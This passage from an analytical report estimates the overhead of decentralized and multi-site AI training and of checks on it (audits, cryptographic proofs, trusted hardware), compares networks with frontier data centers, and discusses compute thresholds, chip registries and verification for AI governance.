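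Liu and Sharma's system, Witnesses, also repeats random steps instead of proving them. At every update, it multiplies the weights by a fixed matrix to get a much smaller set of numbers and records a fingerprint of the result. Training a 2-billion-parameter model with it took at most 1.19 times as long and 1.11 times as much memory. However, this fast version assumes that the trainer cannot extract or imitate a deliberately obscured program running on its own machine. The security proofs assume a cryptographically secure link instead, so the measurements do not include the overhead of that stronger guarantee.

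## Adding up the costs and judging competitiveness

A real network has several of these overheads at once. The totals below are in chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours their owners reserve for the work. Chip-hours include waiting time, so one total covers both delays and extra computation. The baseline is a data center that uses the same chips to produce an equally good model or answer.

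### Pretraining with 20 anonymous peers

Take a permissionless run like Covenant-72B, with updates from 20 peers in each round. Waiting for the network adds a factor of 1.06, and updates that the network never uses add 1.44. For the drift between 20 copies, Epoch AI's rule gives 1.5^(log 20 ÷ log 8), or about 1.8. Together,

1.06 × 1.44 × 1.8 ≈ 2.7

The drift figure is the least reliable of the three, because the rule extrapolates from eight copies of a small model. SparseLoCo, the method that Covenant-72B used, lost only about 8 percent of its computation with eight peers in a small test. Extending that result to 20 peers gives a drift factor of 1.12 instead of 1.8, which lowers the total to 1.7. If peers really had the connection speeds that Lidin and colleagues state, the waiting factor would be 1.62, which would raise the total to 4.2.

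If five checkers each repeat 5 percent of the work and audit every submitted update, the total rises to 2.7 × 1.25, or about 3.4. Auditing only the updates that the network uses would lower it to 3.2. The bigger uncertainty is whether such audits work for pretraining at all, since the OVIG tests covered only fine-tuning a small part of a 4-billion-parameter model.

Proving every step costs far more. The proof has to cover the extra steps caused by drift and, if every peer must prove its work before the network accepts it, the unused updates too. At 1,000 times the original computation, the proofs add

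1,000 × 1.44 × 1.8 ≈ 2,600

times the baseline. Against this, the 2.7 for the training itself hardly matters.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, provides a partial check on these totals. In his simulation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP over connections of 100 megabits per second costs about three times as much as the same run in one place, mostly because of drift. The simulation assumes a single owner, so it includes no unused updates or audits. The comparable figure here is 1.06 × 1.8, or 1.9. His run is about 20 times larger than Covenant-72B and uses more copies, which increases drift. Rahman fitted the simulation to the same experiments by Charles and colleagues and to the results of Covenant-72B, so the two estimates are not independent.

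### One owner with 23 sites

Multi-site training has the lowest overhead. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design puts data centers beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. The data centers would hold about 3.7 million GPUs, which could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. The design's example model has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens.

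The design works because each training step takes long enough to hide the distance.

1. Epoch AI estimates that batches of up to 1.1 billion tokens still train the model efficiently. The run then has about 1.8 million steps, and each can take 4.8 seconds.
2. To add no more than 5 percent to the training time, the sites must exchange their gradients in about 250 milliseconds.
3. A signal needs 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 kilometers of fiber.
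4. At 6 petabits per second, sending the gradients takes almost 200 milliseconds more, for a total of about 220.

Each link needs 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but this is affordable at such a scale. Laying the fiber costs about $290 million, and the switches cost another $120 million. The delay also costs money. If the $150 billion of servers lasts five years, each day of use costs $82 million, so five extra days cost about as much as the whole network. The overhead factor for money is therefore about 1.05 if many runs share the network, and 1.10 if one run pays for all of it.

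The owner could save on fiber by synchronizing less often, but would probably lose money. Extending the 2.4-billion-parameter result from eight copies to 23 gives a drift factor of 1.4. A model with 72 trillion parameters should drift less, but losing even 5 percent of the computation in a single run would cost as much as the entire network.

NVIDIA has tested a similar approach by training a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one large campus where they can get the power. A network of sites has more points of failure, and its owner needs construction permits from many authorities. A campus can also run any future training method, including ones that require more communication. The main reason to use many sites is to get enough electricity. In the United States, requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the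 grid take over 55 months to process, and utilities hesitate to build for one very large customer that might go bankrupt. Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to connect several sites for totals above 10 gigawatts.

### Inference with a proof of every answer

For inference, the proof takes up most of the total chip time. Serving Sable's integer version of a model takes 1.72 times as much chip time as ordinary serving, and the proof adds 74 times as much, for a total of about 76 times. If the peers also split the model over slow connections, which multiplies the serving figure by 1.75 in BloomBee's worst measured case, the total is 1.72 × 1.75 + 74, or about 77 times. Without the split, proving only a random 1 percent of the answers reduces the total to about 2.5 times.

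| Case | Estimate | Range | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-site training, one owner | 1.05 | 1.00–1.10 | The owner can get permits for 4,800 km of fiber |
| Internet pretraining, 20 peers | 2.7 | 1.7–4.2 | Drift at 20 copies follows a rule fitted to eight |
| The same, with 5% audited by five checkers | 3.4 | 1.9–5.4 | Audits tested on fine-tuning also work for pretraining |
| The same, with every step proved | 2,600 | 80–26,000 | Proving speed for small adapters applies to full training |
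| Inference, every answer proved | 76 | 73–204 | The chosen baseline represents ordinary serving |
| Inference, 1% of answers proved | 2.5 | 1.7–4.7 | The same, and the provider cannot predict which answers clients will choose |

The range for audits runs from the 14 percent that OVIG reports to the recalculated 28 percent. The range for proofs of training is wide because a future prover might be as efficient as the best inference provers, and because VeriLoRA's published times might cover only one layer of the model.

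### Matching the check to the doubt

The cheapest sufficient check depends on who doubts whom, and on what the doubting party is allowed to see.

| Method | Who doubts whom | Extra cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five peers | A network doubts individual peers | 4 times the computation | Three of the five lie together |
| Robust averaging | Peers doubt each other's updates | Almost none | Small harmful changes add up, or honest peers with unusual data lose influence |
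| Scoring updates (Gauntlet) | A network doubts its peers but trusts its validators | Under 1%, plus unused updates | An update hides a harmful behavior, or the main validator is dishonest |
| Two providers and a referee (Verde) | A client doubts both providers | 2.3 times the computation | Both return the same false result |
| Auditing 5% of training, five checkers | A client doubts the trainer | 14–28% | The audit misses a single altered interval |
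| Spot-checking 5% of answers | A customer or network doubts the provider | 1–1.7% | The provider cheats only on a few important answers |
| Trusted hardware, tuned software | A customer doubts the operator but trusts the chipmakers | 1–17% for inference, 11–27% for full training | The owner tampers with the machine, or the firmware has a flaw |
| Proof of inference | A customer trusts nobody else | About 75 times the computation | The verifier's code has a bug, or the proven model is not the one the customer wanted |
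| Proof of training | An outsider doubts a trainer who keeps the weights and data secret | About 1,000 times the computation | The data are bad, or the proven formulas contain a mistake |

A permissionless network that trains a public model can combine scoring with audits, because nothing has to be hidden from the checkers. A company that serves a secret model from its own guarded building can use trusted hardware, which adds a few percent of overhead. Proofs make sense for customers who trust neither the operator nor the chipmaker and need certainty about only a few results.

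These methods also differ in what they protect besides correctness. Allen and colleagues distinguish integrity, confidentiality and availability. Trusted hardware can keep a model or a question confidential. A blockchain alone does not, but it can keep running and accepting users even when some participants try to exclude them. A customer who needs two of these properties may have to pay for two methods.

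### Turning overhead into delay

Suppose that a network and a leading company have equally powerful hardware, and that both expand it *g*-fold every year. If the network needs *k* times as much computation for the same result, it can match the company's current model once its hardware has grown *k*-fold. That takes *t* years, where gᵗ = k, so

delay in years = ln k ÷ ln g

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown by a factor of about 5 each year since 2020, with a likely range of 4 to 6.

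| Overhead factor | 4× a year | 5× a year | 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 13 days | 11 days | 10 days |
| 2.7 | 9 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| 3.4 | 11 months | 9 months | 8 months |
| 1,000 | 5.0 years | 4.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 2,600 | 5.7 years | 4.9 years | 4.4 years |

A constant overhead produces a constant delay. A network with an overhead factor of 3.4 would stay about nine months behind the frontier. The delay is short because frontier computation grows quickly. If it only doubled each year, the same overhead would produce a delay of 21 months.

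The formula is very misleading for a network that cannot gather the hardware in the first place. If the leading company trains with S times as much computation as the network, the delay becomes

ln (k × S) ÷ ln g

Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI has estimated, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so S is about 1,000. The FLOP count for Covenant-72B already excludes waiting and unused updates, so *k* includes only drift and is 1.7 for the run's average of 16.9 contributors. The delay is 4.6 years, of which 4.3 are due to lack of hardware.

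A network's delay in model quality can also differ from its delay in computation. Covenant-72B appeared in March 2026, less than three years after the Meta model that it roughly matches, though Meta's model was not the most capable of its time. A network can copy published methods or further train a model that a company has released, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-2. But *k* would grow if the network added thousands of copies to catch up.

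The formula does not apply to inference, because a provider incurs the overhead again for every answer. Knowing when training clusters will be 76 times larger does not help a customer who finds 76 times the usual price too high today.

### How much hardware the networks have

In December 2025, Epoch AI compared training over the internet with training at the largest AI companies. The biggest internet runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier runs. The largest active network, Covenant AI's Templar, ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times less than a leading data center, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. But internet training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. Epoch AI calculated that if both trends continued, internet training would catch up in five and a half years.

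The comparison with the data center was too favorable to the network. The 24.4 peers active in an average round of Covenant-72B had about 195 B200 chips, with a combined peak speed of 8.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's figure for Templar therefore appears to be the theoretical maximum, while its figure for Fairwater assumes that the chips reach 30 percent of their peak. At peak speed, Fairwater is about 1,100 times faster. The gap in useful work was larger, because the 16.9 peers whose updates counted did about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second between them, roughly 4,000 times less than Fairwater could do at 30 percent of its peak.

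The gap has widened since then. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is first on Epoch AI's list from late November 2026, with computing power equal to 1.475 million H100 chips. Epoch AI also finds that the record for the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

| Comparison | December 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest internet run and largest known frontier run | 1,000 times smaller | Still 1,000 times smaller, or 5,000 if the frontier has grown 5-fold since |
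| Largest network and leading data center, both at peak speed | 1,100 times smaller | 3,300 times smaller, if the network has not grown |
| Growth of internet training | 20-fold a year | Far below 20-fold |
| Network as fast as Folding@home | 120 times slower than Fairwater | 360 times slower than Colossus 2 |
| Network worth as much as Bitcoin's | About a 1-gigawatt site | Smaller than Colossus 2 |

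With another year of 20-fold growth, the largest internet run would have reached about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B used a twentieth of that. Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B, two later runs with published figures, used much less than Covenant-72B. One large new run could restore the trend, since such projects are few and irregular. The size of recent frontier training runs is also uncertain, because leading companies publish little about them.

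Folding@home and Bitcoin show how large a decentralized network can become. Folding@home, whose volunteers simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that speed, 100 days of training would use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network uses equipment worth about $30 billion. The same amount of money would buy roughly a gigawatt of AI computing, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concluded that existing networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. By its own figure for Templar, however, Folding@home was less than three times as fast as Templar, and a network with Bitcoin's budget would be about 400 times as fast.

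Neither Folding@home nor Bitcoin mining is directly comparable to decentralized AI. Folding@home's volunteers worked on small independent tasks, so slow connections and drift did not matter. Bitcoin miners earn money from a system that needs no outside customers, and their specialized chips cannot train a model.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, and that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of what was in operation at the end of 2025. Most of the remaining chips are already used to recommend videos, generate images or run smaller companies' models. With an overhead factor of 3.4, a network would need the equivalent of 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's supply, to match Colossus 2.

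A group without much money may find it easier to get chips in one place. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an open research project whose largest run uses computing time donated by the foundation of NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife. The model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token. According to *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, the run needs 11 racks of 72 GPUs for about three months and performs about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than five times the computation in Covenant-72B, with about four times as many chips.

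Marin also allows a rough comparison of efficiency. Its chips should average 4.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, 1.25 times the 3.5 × 10¹⁴ for each active chip in Covenant-72B. This gap is smaller than the factor of 1.53 expected from waiting and unused updates. However, Marin trains a mixture-of-experts model, which needs more communication between chips, so it is a less demanding baseline than a well-tuned run with an ordinary model. The factor of 1.25 also excludes drift.

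### Whether idle chips are cheap enough

Supporters of decentralized training often argue that idle chips are cheap enough to make up for the overhead. To match a rival's cost, a network with overhead factor *k* must pay at most 1/*k* of the rival's price per chip-hour.

| Overhead factor | Discount needed against a rival that rents at cloud prices | Discount needed if the rival's own chips cost half the cloud price |
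|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 41% | 71% |
| 2.7 | 63% | 81% |
| 3.4 | 71% | 85% |

Theta Network's advertised savings of 50 to 70 percent would offset the most optimistic overhead factor. They would offset a factor of 2.7 only near the top of that range, and even 70 percent would fall just short of offsetting 3.4. Under any of these factors, the network would not be cheaper than a company's own chips at half the cloud price.

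The rental prices that can be checked show no such discount. Cruz's figure of $50 per hour for eight B200s is $6.25 per chip, or about $2.75 per H100 equivalent. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, which equals about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. The price would be $5.70 per H100-hour if the deal covered only Colossus 1, or $2.85 if the part of Colossus 2 is equally large. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a premium. A peer that rents its chips may therefore pay about as much for computing power as one of the world's largest customers.

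At $50 per hour per peer, training Covenant-72B would have cost about $2.4 million. The training took about 5,500 rounds of 21 minutes, or 1,950 hours, with an average of 24.4 active peers. Given an overhead factor of 2.7, a data center renting chips at the same price could have trained an equally good model for about $0.9 million.

Idle chips can be much cheaper. If an H100 uses 1 kilowatt, including cooling, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its owner can lend it out for 10 cents an hour without losing money. That is a small fraction of the rental price, so the network would still be much cheaper than renting even with an overhead factor of 3.4. But the owner will accept 10 cents only if nobody else offers more. Epoch AI reports that the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30 percent in 2026 because supply was tight, so the owner of a data-center chip could probably find a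 better-paying customer.

Consumer graphics cards are more likely to be idle, but a network has to split a large model among them. Pluralis needed about 1.6 times as much chip capacity to do this as a data center would need.

Networks can also attract peers by paying them in the network's own cryptocurrency. This changes who pays for the run but not how many chip-hours it takes. Investors who buy the currency hoping its price will rise are in effect subsidizing the training. If the price falls, peers that rent their hardware have to leave. Allen and colleagues call for direct cost comparisons with centralized training because the projects have mostly shown that large runs are feasible, not that they are cheaper.

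### Whether decentralized training can catch up

Some developers and investors expect decentralized networks to reach the frontier. Brukhman (2026), in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, writes that these networks are closing the gap faster than either the United States or China, and that the eventual winner of the AI race may not be a country. Brukhman runs CoinFund, an investment firm that backed decentralized AI early. The claimed pace fits the growth rates up to 2025 but not the runs of 2026, and fast growth from a small base is weak evidence of how long the growth can last.

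Gensyn's *GPT@home* predicts that a future frontier run will need about 20 million H100-equivalents, and that all the leading companies together will need about 100 million. It argues that companies may be unable to put enough chips in one place if factories, power plants or grid connections cannot keep up. It also argues that critics judge decentralized training by outdated methods, and the measurements support this, since communication no longer prevents large runs. The argument about shortages is a weaker case for volunteer networks, because a shortage of chips would raise the price of idle ones too, and a shortage of electricity at single sites favors companies that can connect several of their own sites, at an overhead of about 5 percent.

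Epoch AI expects the leading companies to keep building data centers because they can afford them and use them more efficiently. It considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible, but doubts that decentralized networks will gather enough computing power this decade. Clark (2026) notes in *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B used about 160 chips at a time, while frontier models use tens or hundreds of thousands. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with such networks, but the chip count is not in dispute. He still thinks the technology is worth following, and can imagine distributed training producing many of the models on phones and laptops while the largest models stay in data centers.

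Lockwood (2026), who formerly designed AI clusters at Microsoft, argues in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that ever-larger clusters are no longer essential. In his account, OpenAI's very large model of early 2025 was expensive to run and disappointing, while its first reasoning model succeeded with less hardware. He adds that one giant cluster is harder and more expensive to build than several smaller ones, and attributes the continuing construction mostly to decisions made years earlier. But he also says large clusters let developers discover failures sooner, because a run that takes a month on 10,000 GPUs takes about three days on 100,000 for the same number of chip-hours.

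If Lockwood is right, a decentralized network could train a useful model without matching Colossus 2, and the overhead factor would matter more than the total supply of chips. But the smaller clusters he has in mind still contain thousands of chips with fast connections, and a company that owns several of them can link them with far less overhead than a network of strangers would have.

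## What the costs mean for governing AI through compute

The overhead of decentralized training also matters to governments, because some laws and proposed treaties use the amount of computation to decide which AI models need oversight. If the overhead is low, rules that assume training happens in a few visible places become weaker. Low-overhead verification strengthens these rules, because developers could show that they had complied without revealing their models.

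### Why governments count computation

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes three properties that make computing power easier to regulate than data, algorithms or finished models. Computing power is detectable, because large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because governments can restrict who buys advanced chips. It is also quantifiable, because FLOP give a rough measure of how capable a model is likely to be. The supply is concentrated too. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories made advanced processors, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated production.

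Decentralized training mainly makes computing power harder to detect. A network still needs chips from the same few factories, and its overhead makes it need more of them than a data center would. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls to stay relevant. They suggest the controls also consider chip memory and the equipment that connects chips within one machine.

### Training totals and cluster sizes

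Some rules apply to a training run's total computation. Others apply to the size of a cluster, whatever its owner does with it. The two quantities are related:

training FLOP = peak speed of the cluster × share of that speed achieved × time

The United States briefly had both kinds of rule. Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second and internal connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. A cluster at that speed threshold, running at 40 percent of its peak, would take 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. The government could therefore use the cluster reports to learn who was able to train a reportable model within about a month, before they trained one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

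The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to the total computation used to train a model. Developers of models above it must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Developers must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The notice must include an estimate of the computation and the method used to produce it.

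These duties became enforceable on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it will depend heavily on what developers tell it.

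The EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP may change. Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. The Commission can amend the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. Ansari notes that Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP.

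California's SB 53 already uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. Its most demanding requirements, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law therefore mainly affects large companies rather than volunteer networks.

Proposed treaties go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would also have to be in a monitored facility. The researchers, who work at MIRI, acknowledge that the political will for such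 an agreement does not yet exist.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposes an international agency similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Chips would report their computation to the agency, which could lower the compute limit as algorithms improved.

| Rule | Training total | Cluster size | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Enforceable since August 2026 |
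| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | None | In effect since January 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁰ operations per second, with fast connections | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues | Approval above 10²², ban above 10²⁴ | 16 H100-equivalents | Proposal only |

Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the computation that triggers the EU's systemic-risk duties, and about a two-hundredth of California's threshold. Under the proposed treaty, it would have needed approval, as would INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B. The treaty would have banned Marin's largest run, even though Marin is an open research project training the model in a data center.

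### How overhead affects the two kinds of rule

A threshold on total training compute is stricter for a decentralized network than for a data center, because the network uses part of its compute to make up for drift. With the estimated drift factor of 1.8 for 20 peers, a network that reaches a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has a model as good as one a data center could train with 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If regulators also count the compute spent on updates the network never used, that figure falls to 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Regulators should therefore specify whether discarded work counts.

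Rules about cluster size depend more on training staying in a few visible places. Rahman's modeled costs do not rule out large distributed runs, so these rules need other measures alongside them.

One such measure is to look at who controls the chips instead of where they are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts all the chips one party controls as a single cluster, even if they are in many locations. This definition covers a company that spreads its chips across 23 sites, which is the kind of decentralization with the least overhead. It is harder to apply to a permissionless network, where no single party controls the chips.

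### Whether decentralized training escapes oversight

Kryś and colleagues raise three concerns about training over the internet. More groups could develop powerful models. Governments could find it harder to see who is training what, because no single cloud company would have a complete picture. And in a network without a central coordinator, governments might have nobody they could order to shut down a dangerous model.

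The shutdown problem applies to running a model as well as training it. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't recall them, but Kryś and colleagues point out that running the model for many users still takes specialized chips, which are mostly in large data centers. A government can intervene there, but it would lose that option if scattered machines could run the model just as well. The measured speeds of Petals and BloomBee suggest that scattered machines are still far from doing so for models too large for one machine, at least for users who want quick answers.

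The networks of 2025 and 2026 also had central points, such as Pluralis's own machines, Prime Intellect's trusted cluster and the main validator in Gauntlet's 2025 design. A government could have stopped any of these runs by going to a known company or operator. Kryś and colleagues found no fully decentralized training system in 2025, although some developers say this is their goal.

Permissionless networks are also hard to hide, because they have to advertise for participants and an inspector can join like anyone else. It would probably be harder to find someone responsible for the run than to detect it.

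Epoch AI argues that rules enforced by inspecting large data centers cannot reach models trained without them, so the size of the largest training run feasible over the internet limits what those rules can control. Such runs are still far smaller than frontier runs, but they could exceed some legal thresholds long before they reach the frontier. A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak could exceed the EU's compute threshold in about seven weeks.

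Other researchers think the threat is not yet practical, including Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who call the fears overstated in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, even across several locations, so governments could track their chip purchases. Cloud companies could also tell the government which customers rent large amounts of computing power. A secret network of data centers would need fiber-optic cables between its sites, which would be hard to lay secretly.

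The cost of owning chips is a stronger barrier to large decentralized training runs than the cost of connecting sites. Methods such as DiLoCo need far less bandwidth than Epoch AI's 23-site design, but they do not reduce the number of chips needed, and few organizations can afford hundreds of thousands of them.

Transformer adds that reinforcement learning could change this, because it requires less communication between chips. INTELLECT-2 partly supports that concern. A regulator who looked only at its central cluster would have missed most of the computation, although the cluster still controlled the run.

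Kryś and colleagues also see benefits in decentralization. Hospitals, companies and governments could help train a model on their private data without sending it to anyone else, and jointly owned models could keep power from concentrating in a few companies. They recommend weighing these benefits against the added risk, and suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and people have time to develop defenses.

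### What a checker needs to know

Current laws rely on developers' own figures for how much computation they used. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check those figures.

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four questions. Suppose a company declares that it trained one model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A checker has to find out:

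1. whether the declared training really produced that model;
2. whether the model meets the rules, for example by passing a safety test;
3. whether the company used its known clusters for anything it did not declare;
4. whether it has other clusters that nobody knows about.

Audits and cryptographic proofs of training can check only the work that a company declares. Even a free proof would not show that the company had no hidden cluster. Someone who wanted to break a treaty's rules would choose the violation that checkers were least likely to catch, so strong checks on declared work would not make up for weak checks on hidden clusters.

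A developer near a legal limit on computation is also tempted to do more than it declares, whereas a participant in a paid network is tempted to do less than it claims. Rerunning randomly chosen training steps can still reveal extra training of the declared model, because the rerun steps will not lead to the next declared checkpoint, but it cannot reveal that the developer trained a second model.

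| Claim | Possible check | Added cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company serves the model that it declared | Spot-check 5% of answers | 1–1.7% | Usable now, if the checker may see the weights |
| The same, with secret weights | Trusted hardware | 1–17% with tuned software | Usable now, if the checker trusts the chipmakers and the site |
| The declared training produced the model | Repeat 5% of the training, with five checkers | 14–28% | Tested only on fine-tuning |
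| The same, with no access to weights or data | Cryptographic proof of training | About 1,000 times the training | Too expensive for large models |
| Known clusters did no undeclared work | Power sensors and devices that record network traffic | Not measured | Needs research |
| There are no hidden clusters | Inspections, chip registries and whistleblowers | Mostly staff and administration | Partly usable now |

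### Checking secret models without proofs

A company would not send its weights to a foreign inspector, but Baker and colleagues suggest a way to check its model without the 1,000-fold overhead of a proof. Both sides would guard a small "trusted cluster" where the check runs. The inspectors could trust the results because they supply and secure the computers. The company controls what leaves the building, so the inspectors might learn only whether the model passed.

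Repeating 1 percent of a 10²⁵-FLOP run would take 1,000 H100s about three days, at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, and would cost about $170,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour. Proving the same 1 percent cryptographically would cost about $170 million. The first figure excludes the building, the guards and the developer's work in saving checkpoints, but these would have to add about $170 million before the proof became cheaper.

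Trusted hardware is already useful for smaller claims. Baker and colleagues mention a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined used it to run confidential safety evaluations. Ansari rates trusted hardware as needing more research before it can verify compliance by governments, partly because GPUs could not yet protect computations across several chips. Newer chips can, but protecting a cluster of thousands is still unproven, and physical tampering remains a weakness.

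Governments could require more secure chips, but replacing the old ones would be expensive. Four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore also consider separate devices that attach to existing chips. Some would record network traffic, and others would measure power use and compare it with the amount the declared work should need.

These devices don't rely on the security of the AI chips, but their estimates would be imprecise. At a data center that performs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, a 5 percent error is 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Measurements this accurate could support a limit on the largest runs, but not a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, because the error is larger than that. Monitoring every chip would also take millions of devices. Inspectors could use fewer, such as one for each rack of servers, if they accepted larger errors.

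### Finding the chips

A chip registry would give every advanced chip an identity number and record who owns it, from the factory until it is destroyed. Inspectors could then visit a random sample to check that the chips are where their owners say they are. If 1 percent of registered chips are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Such checks work equally well whether the owner keeps the chips in one building or many, and they cost little compared with AI training.

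The main difficulty is the chips that companies have already sold. Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty would have to find these too, because the danger comes from the total number of unmonitored chips, not their share of all chips. They propose combining sales records, electricity data, inspections and intelligence to find them. Baker and colleagues would consider exempting people who own only a few chips.

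Location checks could reduce the number of visits. A trusted server sends a chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. The message can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 1,200 kilometers, so the chip is no more than 600 kilometers away. Servers in several places can narrow down the chip's location. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

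A location check can show that a chip is in a certain country, but not what it is computing. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, since the cause may be a slow connection. The check is reliable only if the secret key never leaves the chip.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

The people who work on AI models are another source of evidence, and the one that depends least on how a developer arranges its chips. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors for GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees privately compare their employer's declarations with what they know, meet inspectors regularly and receive rewards for reporting violations. The EU already has a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI developers, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news site Yicai.

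Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, national intelligence, security features in chips, network monitors and power sensors. Each layer could in principle answer all four questions, so a failure in one would not leave a gap. The layers that rely on people could start soon, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. A government might staff a project with a small, loyal team, and AI could reduce the number of employees needed. The technical layers could give more precise answers, but they need years of development and testing.

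Baker and colleagues designed the system for projects that use thousands of advanced AI chips for several months. They acknowledge that a huge network of consumer devices would undermine the technical layers, which focus on those chips. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could still expose such a network because it would involve so many people.

### How long compute limits can work

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, rejects the general approach. He argues that AI is a product of the whole system of computers, networks, data and software, rather than a separate technology. Governing AI in general would then mean controlling all computing, which he considers unrealistic.

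Supporters of compute rules can reply that they do not need to control every computer. Frontier training still takes huge numbers of specialized chips from a few factories, and the proposals of Baker and colleagues do not cover ordinary computing. This is a good answer for now, but it weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, 11 months of progress would offset a 2.7-fold overhead. If this continued long enough, consumer computers could train models that are dangerous by today's standards, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those computers.

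Their solution is to restrict some AI research as well as training, which they admit is controversial and normally a bad idea. Baker and colleagues instead accept that no compute limit can hold back a particular capability forever. They see verification as a way to learn about new capabilities early and prepare defenses before the capabilities spread.

In either case, the slowest methods may be ready too late. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to measure and report their own computation would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use, or at least five and a half years in total. If algorithms keep improving at the same rate, a model that now takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train will by then take about 2.4 × 10²², slightly less than Pluralis-8B used in 2026.
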